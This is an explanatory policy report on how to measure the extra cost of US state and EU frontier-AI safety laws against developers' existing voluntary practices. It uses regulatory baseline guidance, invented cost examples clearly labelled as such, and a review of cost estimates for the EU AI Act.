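# The added cost of turning frontier AI developers' voluntary safety practices into law

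## What do frontier developers already do, and which laws now require it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023 several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to tell the public how they limit the risks. Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to do much of this, and the European Union has its own rules. How much these laws cost depends a good deal on how much of the required work the companies were already doing.

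Supporters of the laws tend to say that companies were already doing most of what the laws require. Alex Bores, the New York Assemblymember who wrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, said that it "will not require many changes" from what "the vast majority" of AI companies currently do. Rinehart (2025) quotes this line to dispute it in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Bores also said that the bill largely replicates promises the companies had made to governments. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a June 2025 news report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as saying: "We're holding them to even less than what they promised."

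According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, much of the law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow." CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." New York's legislature included a version of this claim in its statute. In the findings of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, it credits the major developers with having made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but adds that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient."

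These statements differ. Bores refers to the vast majority of companies, while Brookings describes what major companies claim. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, attributes the practices to only "a few frontier developers" and gives Anthropic as the example. Tran adds that California's law also requires transparency from laboratories that have lagged, such as Elon Musk's xAI. Tran's wording is the safest of the three because a law also binds the developers that have lagged, and a duty that adds very little cost for Anthropic may be new work for xAI.

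Also, Bores was describing the June 2025 bill, which New York has since rewritten, so his sentence may not apply to the current act.

Opponents mostly do not deny that the practices exist. The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told New York's legislative leaders that the bill would create a compliance bureaucracy and distract from "existing risk identification and mitigation efforts." Rinehart asks why a company whose safety protocols already work should have to keep five years of records. Both object to what the law adds to existing practice. The companies' own conduct is harder to interpret. Anthropic endorsed the California law and, according to Brookings, noted that its requirements largely match what the company already did. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the law and warned of duplicative reporting, whereas Brookings reports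 that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Companies do not usually lobby against rules that cost them nothing, though they may have been more worried about later rules in other states than about California's.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The New York text defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. California and Illinois use the same revenue threshold, and in all three states most of the duties fall on large developers.

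Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many firms that covers. Brookings estimates about five to eight under California's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also says that no current model reaches the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with its own list. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, names three models above the threshold (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and concludes that the law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably a minimum, because it relies on outside estimates of training runs. Either count is small enough that one could check a claim about what "companies already do" firm by firm.

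### The practices

Before releasing a model, developers usually start by testing it for dangerous capabilities that could help a malicious person, such as planning the steps toward a biological weapon or finding and exploiting a flaw in widely used software. In red-teaming, a related exercise, people act as attackers and try to get the model to do what it is supposed to refuse. Outsiders do some of this work. According to CSIS, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before public release. A June 2026 executive order set up a wider scheme for such access, which is also voluntary.

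A safety framework is a developer's published policy for acting on test results. In it, the developer names the severe risks it worries about and sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. The framework also describes the precautions that must be in place once a model reaches a threshold, and who decides whether the model may be released. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that several companies' frameworks had much in common with the safety measures in the EU's code. The comparison covers written policies, so it doesn't show how closely the companies follow them.

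The transparency report accompanies a particular model, and most developers call it a system card or model card. It typically describes what the model is for, where it performs badly, which risk tests the developer ran and the results. New York's act accepts a system card or model card as compliance if it contains the required information.

Developers secure their model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove the developer's safeguards, so developers limit which employees can access the files and defend them against intruders.

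All nine schemes CSIS compared include a safety framework, at least partial publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All but one (Anthropic's own proposal for legislation) also include security measures. CSIS attributes the overlap to "coevolution": the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups advised on both the voluntary schemes and the laws over about two years. This complicates the claim that the laws codify existing practice. Companies developed some of the practices when they could already see legislation coming, and legislators wrote some of the provisions around what companies said they could accept. The laws resemble industry practice partly because legislators removed requirements that did not match it. California's legislature added mandatory third-party evaluation to its bill in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar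 duty.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of public promises stand behind most of these practices. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies undertook to

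- have insiders and outsiders red-team their models before release, for biological, chemical and cyber risks among others;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft and insider threats;
- give outsiders a way to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop means, such as watermarks, for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
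- publish reports on each significant new model's capabilities, limits and appropriate uses;
- do research on the risks AI poses to society, and build systems that help with large social problems.

Commitments that referred to particular models covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

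The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) signed later, bringing the total to 20, according to CSIS.

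The Seoul text went beyond the White House text mainly on thresholds. Each company promised to set out the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if its precautions could not keep it there. Each was to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. CSIS nonetheless ranks the Seoul text as one of the two lightest of the nine schemes it compared, because the text left so much to each company's judgment. It has no protection for whistleblowers, for instance.

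Neither document carried a penalty, so under their terms a company that broke its commitments risked only embarrassment. Bores told IAPP that legislators had seen "behavior that didn't add up to those commitments." Signing is also poor evidence that a company follows the practices, since xAI, Tran's example of a laboratory that lagged, signed at Seoul.

### The laws up to December 2026

Four laws now cover this ground.

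- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires, in the summary of Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), published safety frameworks and transparency reports, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the state amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, with broadly similar duties.
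- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the National Law Review dates its main duties, including a yearly independent audit, from January 1, 2028.
- The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has since August 2025 required the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a company can do so.

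The European threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than the American one, and CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

The state laws have become more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment left the core transparency requirements largely intact but narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties by replacing a test of computing cost with the revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as still being implemented, with the state yet to decide matters such as how detailed a safety framework must be.

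Federal law could still override, or preempt, state AI laws, but so far it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on these laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main attempts at preemption over the past year was a statute.

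The bill that would most directly affect frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. As first written, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that reverses much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the outline as preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. On December 2 Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive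 federal legislation. For now, a large developer has to plan for all three state laws.

### Compared with what?

Whether these laws require much new work depends on what they are compared with, and Bores makes two different comparisons in a sentence quoted by Rinehart. He first says that most companies will not have to change much, which compares the law with what they do now. He then says that under the act no company will stand to gain financially by skimping on safety or dropping its plan, which compares the law with what companies would do later if nothing held them to their plans.

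*The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, by Bores, gives an example of the second kind. Company A spends six months on safety testing, but its competitor spends three and launches first, so Company A cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. The RAISE Act doesn't set a length for testing, but suppose a law did hold Company A to its original six months. The law would add nothing to what the company does today, but it would add five months of testing per model compared with the one month that competition would have led to. For a company that does no testing, all six months would be new. The added cost of the same rule therefore depends on the baseline, and anyone who calls it small has to specify which baseline they are using.

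## What is the cost of a new rule measured against?

Government economists measure the cost of a new rule against a baseline, and several agencies have published guidance on choosing one. Some of the fullest guidance is in chapter 5 of the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (third edition, 2024). The EPA defines the baseline as the "best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation." Its analysts describe one future with the rule and one without it, and count the differences as the rule's costs and benefits.

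Comparing costs before and after a rule can give a very different answer from comparing costs with and without it. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety testing this year and would have spent $14 million next year anyway, because it plans to release more models. If a law takes effect and the developer spends $15 million next year, its spending rises by $5 million, but the law caused only $1 million of that increase. The EPA mentions the opposite case of an industry that is shrinking or moving abroad, where a rule will probably cost less than in a stable industry.

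### Official guidance

Federal agencies generally use Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of January 31, directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which is now in force. The EPA's guidelines still cite the 2023 version.

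The change makes little difference to the choice of baseline. *Baselines*, a short guide from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, lists what the 2003 circular tells agencies to consider: how the market is evolving, outside changes that affect costs and benefits, coming changes in other regulations, and how far companies comply with existing rules. The circular also warns that analysts who assume technology will stand still, when it probably won't, will overstate both the costs and the benefits of a rule. The 2023 revision treated the baseline as a forecast too, according to Whittington's comments on it, *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*.

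The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) similarly defines the costs of a new legal provision as those that come on top of "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the provision. An older Commission method for paperwork costs, *The EU 'Standard Cost Model'*, expresses business-as-usual costs as a percentage of all administrative costs, which analysts get from expert judgment or interviews with businesses. The rest of the cost comes from activities that businesses would stop if no law required them. A list of AI developers' current practices is therefore only a starting point for estimating business as usual, because a company might later drop some of those practices if no law required them.

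All of this guidance is for officials who prepare proposals or write regulations. It does not bind a state legislature, but the same reasoning applies to a statute.

The EPA's advice on voluntary action comes closest to the situation of AI developers. Polluting companies sometimes cut emissions before any rule requires it, and the EPA lists several motives: better public relations, lower legal risk, access to the resources of a government program, and the hope of avoiding regulation. The EPA advises its analysts to account for such measures in the baseline, and lets them include those that companies would take without the new rule. The last motive complicates this, because if a company acted in expectation of a rule, part of what it spent beforehand is a cost of that rule.

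AI developers may well have changed their behavior in anticipation of laws, since their voluntary schemes and the laws developed side by side. A developer that wrote its safety framework in 2024 may have been concerned about its models, preparing for a law, or hoping to prevent one. The EPA allows an analysis to start before a rule is final when companies have changed their behavior a great deal in anticipation. It suggests two clear starting dates, the signing of the authorizing statute and the formal proposal of the rule. But it concedes that analysts will find it hard to separate what companies did because of the coming rule from what they did for other reasons.

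Analysts also have to decide how much compliance to assume. The EPA usually assumes full compliance with existing rules, even where some firms break them, and runs a second analysis where there is evidence of violations. For a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work, it assumed that 75 percent of firms would comply, based on the construction industry's record with earlier safety rules.

The assumption of full compliance applies to rules, so it does not cover voluntary commitments. A better parallel in the EPA guidelines is an international agreement that needs domestic action before it takes effect. Analysts can include compliance with such an agreement in the baseline only if they can justify the claim that companies would meet the standard on their own. By the same reasoning, analysts would have to check whether a developer carries out the practices it promised in the Seoul commitments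 of 2024 before including them in the baseline.

The EPA adds that firms may break rules mainly where compliance is expensive. If developers behave the same way, counting promises overstates existing practice. A company could keep nine promises out of ten and still avoid half the total cost, if the tenth cost as much as the other nine combined.

### A formula for the added cost

The added cost of a law can be written as

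added cost = Σ c × (1 − b) + L

where

- c is the gross cost of one duty for one firm, including whatever the firm already spends on it;
- b is the business-as-usual share, the part of that cost the firm would bear without the law, from 0 to 1;
- L is the cost of legal force, which firms bear because a practice has become enforceable, such as the cost of legal review.

The sign Σ means that one works out c × (1 − b) for every duty at every firm and adds up the results.

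In this invented example, a new law requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, test its new models and report the results, and hire an outside auditor every year. The developer already has a framework and does most of the testing, but it has never hired an auditor. The amounts below are also invented and are per year.

| Duty | Gross cost (c) | Business-as-usual share (b) | Cost beyond existing practice, c × (1 − b) |
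|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | $2 million | 0.9 | $0.2 million |
| Testing and transparency reports | $10 million | 0.8 | $2 million |
| Third-party audit | $3 million | 0 | $3 million |
| Total | $15 million | | $5.2 million |

If legal force costs $1 million, the added cost is $6.2 million, or about 41 percent of the gross compliance cost. An opponent of the law could truthfully say that its duties cost this company $15 million a year, and a supporter that the company already does most of what the law requires.

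The audit accounts for a fifth of the gross cost but more than half of the $5.2 million. A law that is nine-tenths existing practice can therefore be fairly expensive if the remaining tenth is a costly duty that nobody performs yet. Anyone who uses a single percentage for all duties together, as in the Standard Cost Model, also has to weight b by cost. The plain average of the three shares is about 0.57, which would give $6.5 million instead of $5.2 million. The correct overall share is about 0.65, because the developer already bears $9.8 million of the $15 million.

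Mistakes about b matter most for the expensive duties. If the developer would do only 60 percent of the testing without the law, rather than 80 percent, the added cost rises by $2 million, or about a third. The same mistake about the safety framework would add only $0.4 million. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out what developers spend on testing before studying the details of their frameworks. The EPA's general advice is likewise to put the most work into the parts of the baseline that most affect the result.

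A second hypothetical developer of the same size has done much less, with shares of 0.3 for the framework, 0.2 for testing and 0 for the audit. Its cost beyond existing practice is $12.4 million. With the same $1 million for legal force, its added cost is $13.4 million, more than twice the first developer's. The law's added cost for the two developers combined is $19.6 million. The formula accounts for these differences by giving each firm its own b.

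When b is 1 for every duty, the first part of the formula is zero and only L remains, so a law that copied existing practice exactly would still cost something. The EPA notes, for example, that a regulation can impose a cost by removing a future option, even one that a company would probably never have used. A developer that is free to drop its safety framework loses that option when a law requires the framework.

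The formula covers only what developers pay. The European Commission also counts the public cost of monitoring, inspections and court cases, and indirect costs such as higher prices for customers or less investment. The Commission separates one-off costs from recurring ones, and b can differ between the two. A developer that already has a framework has paid to draft it and now pays only for upkeep, while a newcomer has to pay for both.

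### Static and dynamic baselines

In the table above, b describes what the developer does now. A static baseline keeps those shares fixed for as long as the law lasts. A dynamic baseline lets them change, because companies may drop practices under pressure from competitors or adopt new ones after an accident. Whittington points out that a static baseline is also a forecast that nothing will change, and considers that forecast unlikely to come true.

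The Mercatus Center gives the example of an accident at an industrial plant. Other companies learn from it and change their plants without a government order. Those changes belong in the baseline, and they reduce both the costs and the benefits of a later rule meant to prevent the same kind of accident.

Agencies have often handled baselines badly. When the Mercatus Center graded federal analyses from 2008 to 2010, the average score for baselines was 2.4 out of 5, and 19 of 72 rules scored 0 or 1. In 2010 the Department of Labor proposed a rule on coal dust in mines and assumed that the number of citations for violations would stay at the previous year's level. It gave no evidence for this assumption and did not check earlier years for a trend.

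A baseline forecast can also be too pessimistic. In 1997 the EPA evaluated the Clean Air Act by comparing actual air quality with a baseline that assumed nothing else would have cleaned the air. In that baseline, six American metropolitan areas had worse air than Bombay. The EPA put the law's benefits at between $6 trillion and $50 trillion, a range the Mercatus Center considers far too high. Comparing a new AI law with a world in which developers do no safety testing would be a similar mistake. Some developers had frameworks and testing programs before any of the state laws passed, so the comparison would credit the laws with work the companies had already chosen to do.

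Without a law, the first invented developer could carry on exactly as it does now for the next five years, cut back on testing because a competitor releases models faster, or improve by starting to pay for part of an outside audit because its customers ask for one. With the same gross costs and the same $1 million for legal force, the added cost in the fifth year would be as follows in each case.

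| Without the law, the developer's practice | b, framework | b, testing | b, audit | Added cost of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | $6.2 million |
| weakens | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | $10.8 million |
| improves | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $3.6 million |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, although the law and the gross cost are the same in all three rows. Which row is most realistic depends on evidence about how developers behave when no rule binds them. The table may also be awkward for both sides, because people who believe competition will wear down voluntary safety work should expect the laws to cost more than they seem to today, while people who trust the companies to keep improving should expect them to cost less.

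### Costs and benefits from the same baseline

A cost-benefit analysis gives the wrong total if it measures a law's costs against one baseline and its benefits against another. A supporter might say that a law costs almost nothing because companies already do the work, and also that it will prevent disasters because companies would otherwise stop. Either claim could be true, but they can't both be true of the same future, because the first assumes a static baseline and the second a dynamic one in which practice weakens. Bores comes close to combining them when he compares the New York act first with current practice and then with what companies would do later without it. He was not doing a cost-benefit analysis, and his two points are compatible if the first is about this year and the second about later years.

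The EPA requires its analysts to estimate costs and benefits from the same assumptions about the future. If they use more than one baseline, they must not combine results from different ones.

The example of the invented developer can show how much this matters if we assume that the three duties together prevent $25 million of harm a year compared with doing none of them, and that this benefit shrinks in proportion to what the company would do anyway.

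- If practice stays the same, the law brings benefits of about $8.7 million and costs $6.2 million, a net gain of about $2.5 million.
- If practice weakens, it brings about $16.3 million and costs $10.8 million, a net gain of about $5.5 million.
- If practice improves, it brings about $4.3 million and costs $3.6 million, a net gain of about $0.7 million.

A supporter who took the cost from the first line and the benefit from the second would report a gain of about $10.1 million, nearly twice the largest gain on any single line. An opponent who took the cost from the second line and the benefit from the first would report a loss of about $2.1 million, even though the law's benefit exceeds its cost on all three lines.

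The net gain falls as existing practice improves because the law has less left to change. Under these assumptions, the net benefit in millions of dollars is (25 − 15) × (1 − b) − 1, where b is now the overall share weighted by cost. It reaches zero when b is 0.9 rather than 1 because L stays at $1 million however much the developer already does. The EPA calls a value like this a switch point because the recommendation changes there. Above 0.9, the remaining improvement would not cover the cost of legal force.

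In 2012 the EPA proposed limits on greenhouse gas emissions from new coal-fired power plants. It estimated that the rule would have no costs and no benefits, because it expected nobody to build such plants in the years it studied. The Mercatus Center praised the EPA for not crediting the rule with a change the market was already making. But it asked why the agency should issue the rule at all, and suggested waiting to see whether anyone planned a new plant. The EPA answered that the rule would produce net benefits if circumstances changed.

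The same argument applies to AI laws that copy existing practice. If developers were certain to keep their practices, the laws would achieve little at little cost, and it would be reasonable to wait. The reasonable case for passing them now is that developers might drop these practices, but anyone who makes that case should also state the higher cost it implies.

### Using several baselines

Because nobody knows what would have happened without the rule, an analyst who wants it to look good can choose a baseline that makes the benefits large or the costs small, and one who wants it to look bad can do the opposite. Whittington considers this a real risk. He recommends making the use of several dynamic baselines standard practice, so that readers can see the assumptions and how far the result depends on them. He thinks this reduces the bias "to some extent."

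He gives another reason for using several. People may disagree about the future because they interpret the science differently or hold different ideas about property rights, and they may not accept an analysis that leaves out the future they expect. This seems to fit the dispute over AI laws, where one side expects competition to make companies cut safety testing and the other expects companies to keep improving it.

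The EPA is more reluctant, because it thinks one well-defined baseline is usually enough and extra ones make an analysis complicated and easier to misread. But it makes an exception where analysts cannot settle on a single reasonable description of the world without the rule. Its example is the 2019 repeal of a 2015 rule on which waters federal law protects. The EPA used several baselines there because nobody knew how many states would keep protecting their waters to the 2015 standard on their own, and the answer had a large effect on the results.

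The future of voluntary AI safety practice looks at least as uncertain as that, so Whittington's advice seems better here. Two or three baselines would probably be enough, if the analyst reports both costs and benefits for each. If all three rows in the invented developer's table appeared together, nobody could present $3.6 million or $10.8 million as the only possible answer.

In 2011 the Department of Transportation compared three versions of a rule that would have required electronic recording devices in certain commercial vehicles against three baselines. The Mercatus Center describes this analysis as a model of good practice. The first baseline left out another regulation the department was proposing at about the same time, and the other two included different versions of that regulation. The department also allowed for an existing decline in violations and crashes. One version of the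 rule had the highest net benefits against all three baselines, so the department could prefer it without first deciding what would happen to the other regulation. If the best version had depended on the baseline, the department would have had to decide which future was most likely, or wait.

The department's baselines differed in which other regulations it assumed would exist. The same question arises for AI laws, because three states have passed laws with similar duties and Congress may pass another.

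### When laws overlap

Suppose two laws would each cost a developer 10 if it were the only law, and 8 of that 10 would pay for work both laws require, such as writing a safety framework. The other 2 might pay for a few reports specific to each law. A developer under both laws does the shared work once, so the two together cost 10 + 10 − 8 = 12.

| Order | Cost of the first law | Cost of the second law | Total |
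|---|---|---|---|
| Law A, then law B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Law B, then law A | 10 | 2 | 12 |

An analyst who measures the two laws one after the other will assign a cost of 10 to the first and 2 to the second, for a total of 12 in either order. The EPA calls this the adding-up condition, meaning that the costs of several rules, measured one after another, should add up to the cost of the same duties in a single rule. If an analyst assesses each law as if the other did not exist, the two figures add up to 20, which is 8 too high. If the supporters of each law treat the other as already in place, both groups will claim a cost of 2, and the sum will be 4, which is 8 too low.

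On March 10, 2005, the EPA finalized a rule to reduce sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, and five days later it finalized another on mercury. The equipment that companies would install for the first rule also removed some mercury, so the EPA counted that reduction in the baseline for the mercury rule. The mercury rule therefore appeared to do much less than it would have if the EPA had issued it a week earlier.

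When the order of rules is clear, the EPA analyzes them in that order. The baseline includes final rules, even if they have not fully taken effect, and final state regulations. The main baseline excludes rules that an agency has only proposed, because they may change or never become final. When agencies develop rules at the same time, the EPA says that no order is theoretically correct and that analysts should choose a reasonable one and explain it.

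By that method, an analyst would compare California's law with voluntary practice, New York's with voluntary practice plus California's law, and Illinois's with voluntary practice plus both earlier laws. For developers that all three laws cover, the analyst would attribute most of the cost of the shared duties to California's law. The cost attributed to Illinois's law would come mainly from its new requirements, such as the yearly audit.

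This changes the meaning of the claim that a law adds little. When Bores said in June 2025 that the New York bill would not require many changes, California had not yet passed its law, so he was comparing the bill with voluntary practice. The same claim about New York's act today could be true simply because California already requires the work. In the formula, an earlier law raises b for every later one, but it does not show that companies would have done the work by choice. For the same reason, an analyst measuring the cost of California's law cannot use practice in late 2026 as a baseline, since the law may have caused some of it.

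The two laws in the example share 8 out of 10 only if one piece of work satisfies both. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the existing state laws, voluntary commitments and EU code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. If such differences cut the shared work from 8 to 6, the cost of the second law doubles from 2 to 4, and the total rises from 12 to 14. New York's amendments of March 2026 brought its act closer to California's, which should have increased the shared work and lowered the total.

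Whittington suggests a way around the problem of order. When an agency first issues a temporary rule and later a stricter final one, he recommends one analysis of the extra effect of the final rule and another of the total effect of both rules compared with no rule. For New York's act, this would mean reporting both the 2 and the 12. The 2 is useful for deciding whether New York should have its own law when California already has one, and the 12 for deciding whether states should regulate these developers at all.

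### A federal law that replaces state laws

OpenAI's policy proposal of June 2, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have Congress adopt the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. These include risk evaluations, published frameworks and transparency reports, yearly independent audits, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protection. Congress would then preempt state laws that deal with the same risks. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" because the states work out the rules first and the federal government then adopts them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, repeated the idea that July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

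The cost of such a law depends heavily on whether the baseline includes the state laws. In the example of two state laws that cost 12 together, suppose the 2 for the second law is duplicate reporting. A federal law that requires the same work with a single set of reports then costs 10. That adds 10 compared with a world without state laws, but saves 2 compared with the present, where the state laws would otherwise stay in force.

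Under the EPA's method, the state laws belong in the baseline, so the federal law would count as a small saving. But very little of the safety benefit could then be credited to it, because the states already require the testing and the audits. Its main benefits would be the saving and any safety added by duties that go beyond the state laws. Someone who argues that the federal law costs nothing and also protects the country from catastrophe is again mixing two baselines, unless the protection comes from those further duties.

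The saving also depends on what other states do. If five more states passed laws that each added 2, the state laws would cost 22, and a federal law that replaced them all at 10 would save 12. Companies that warn about a patchwork of state rules often have a future like this in mind. The EPA would not allow it in the main baseline because those laws do not exist yet, but an analyst could show it as an alternative. If the courts instead struck down the state laws, a federal law with the same duties would add nearly the full 10.

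The White House order of January 2025 also limits the total incremental cost of an agency's new regulations and tells agencies to offset new costs by removing existing regulations. It exempts national security rules, which might include some rules on AI. An agency whose rule isn't exempt would have a reason to keep the state laws in the baseline, because the rule would then count as a saving.

After the switch, only the federal law would impose these duties. If Congress later repealed it and the states did not pass their laws again, developers would be free of the full 10. The official estimates would then show a saving of 2 when the federal law passed and another of 10 when it was repealed, although companies did almost the same work throughout. Adding up the estimates over the years gives the wrong total unless the original cost of the state laws is included.

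OpenAI's proposal also contains duties that the state laws do not. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for its evaluation before public release. The center could recommend precautions but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The state laws do not reduce the added cost of this duty, but voluntary practice does for some developers. CSIS reports that five already have agreements with the center for this kind of testing, so their b is above zero. A fixed procedure for every major model could still require much more than the current agreements.

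Khan worries about the timing. Congress can end state laws on the day a federal law takes effect, but the center would need years to develop methods for some of the evaluations, and few qualified auditors exist so far. If preemption came first, the state duties would end before the federal ones worked. During that gap, developers would save up to the full 12, and their safety practices would again be voluntary.

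## What did published cost estimates for AI laws assume about existing practice?

Few people have estimated the cost of AI laws, and their results vary widely. One estimate was 17 percent of the value of an AI product, and another was less than a tenth of a percent of the investment in a very large model. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different laws and products of very different sizes. They also assume different things about what companies were already doing, which is the business-as-usual share b in the formula for added cost. Some of them assume a value for b without stating it.

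### The study for the European Commission

The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that a school uses to decide whom to admit, and had no special rules for frontier models. To estimate the cost, the Commission hired CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of compliance for an average product that costs €170,000 to develop, which they called an AI unit. They listed the tasks in each of five requirements that the European Commission was considering and took the time for each task from the German government's standard tables. They valued that time at €32 an hour and added the cost of extra staff, data and security testing.

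| Requirement | Yearly cost per AI unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.22 percent of €170,000. This is a gross cost, so only a company that did none of the work already would have to pay it in full.

Renda and colleagues then allowed for existing practice. They had no survey of what AI developers did, so they assumed that data-intensive industries were better prepared, partly because those industries had already adapted to the EU's data protection law. They assumed that the IT industry, the most data-intensive, could avoid half the cost, and they scaled the other industries' savings in proportion to their data intensity. Transport, for example, scored about a ninth as high as IT, so they assumed it could avoid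 5.6 percent.

If these shares stay fixed, existing practice lowers the total cost by about 9 percent. But Renda and colleagues assumed that other industries would gradually catch up with IT, which raised the reduction to 36 percent in 2025. That lowered the cost from 17 to 11 percent of an AI unit's value.

The limit of one half is an assumption, and data intensity is a rough stand-in for whether a company tests its AI products. The catch-up is a bigger problem because Renda and colleagues attribute it to companies getting used to the new requirements, and they tied its timing to the law's expected passage in 2022. Companies would not have made that adjustment without the law, so some of the 36 percent does not belong in a baseline. If the law covered every AI system, the cost across the EU in 2025 would be a little over €10 billion without the catch-up. Renda and colleagues put it at €7.3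 billion with the catch-up and €11.4 billion with no allowance for existing practice.

The assumed wage matters at least as much. Most of the experts at a workshop told Renda and colleagues that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it, including for the extra staff, raises the gross cost from 17 to about 31 percent of an AI unit's value.

### The €31 billion figure

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, published its own figures in July 2021. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and projected that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent.

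In September 2021, CEPS objected to how Mueller had used figures from its own study. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) describes two errors. Mueller applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the original study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. He also assumed that no company already met any of the requirements.

CEPS had to guess how Mueller reached his total, but the arithmetic supports its guess. The study gives yearly costs under a higher and a lower forecast of the AI market. Under the higher forecast, the costs for 2021 to 2025 add up as follows.

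| | No allowance for existing practice | With the study's allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Law covers all AI systems | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| Law covers 10 percent of them | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Mueller's figure matches the top left cell. The study's own assumptions give the figure in the bottom right cell, which is about a thirteenth as large.

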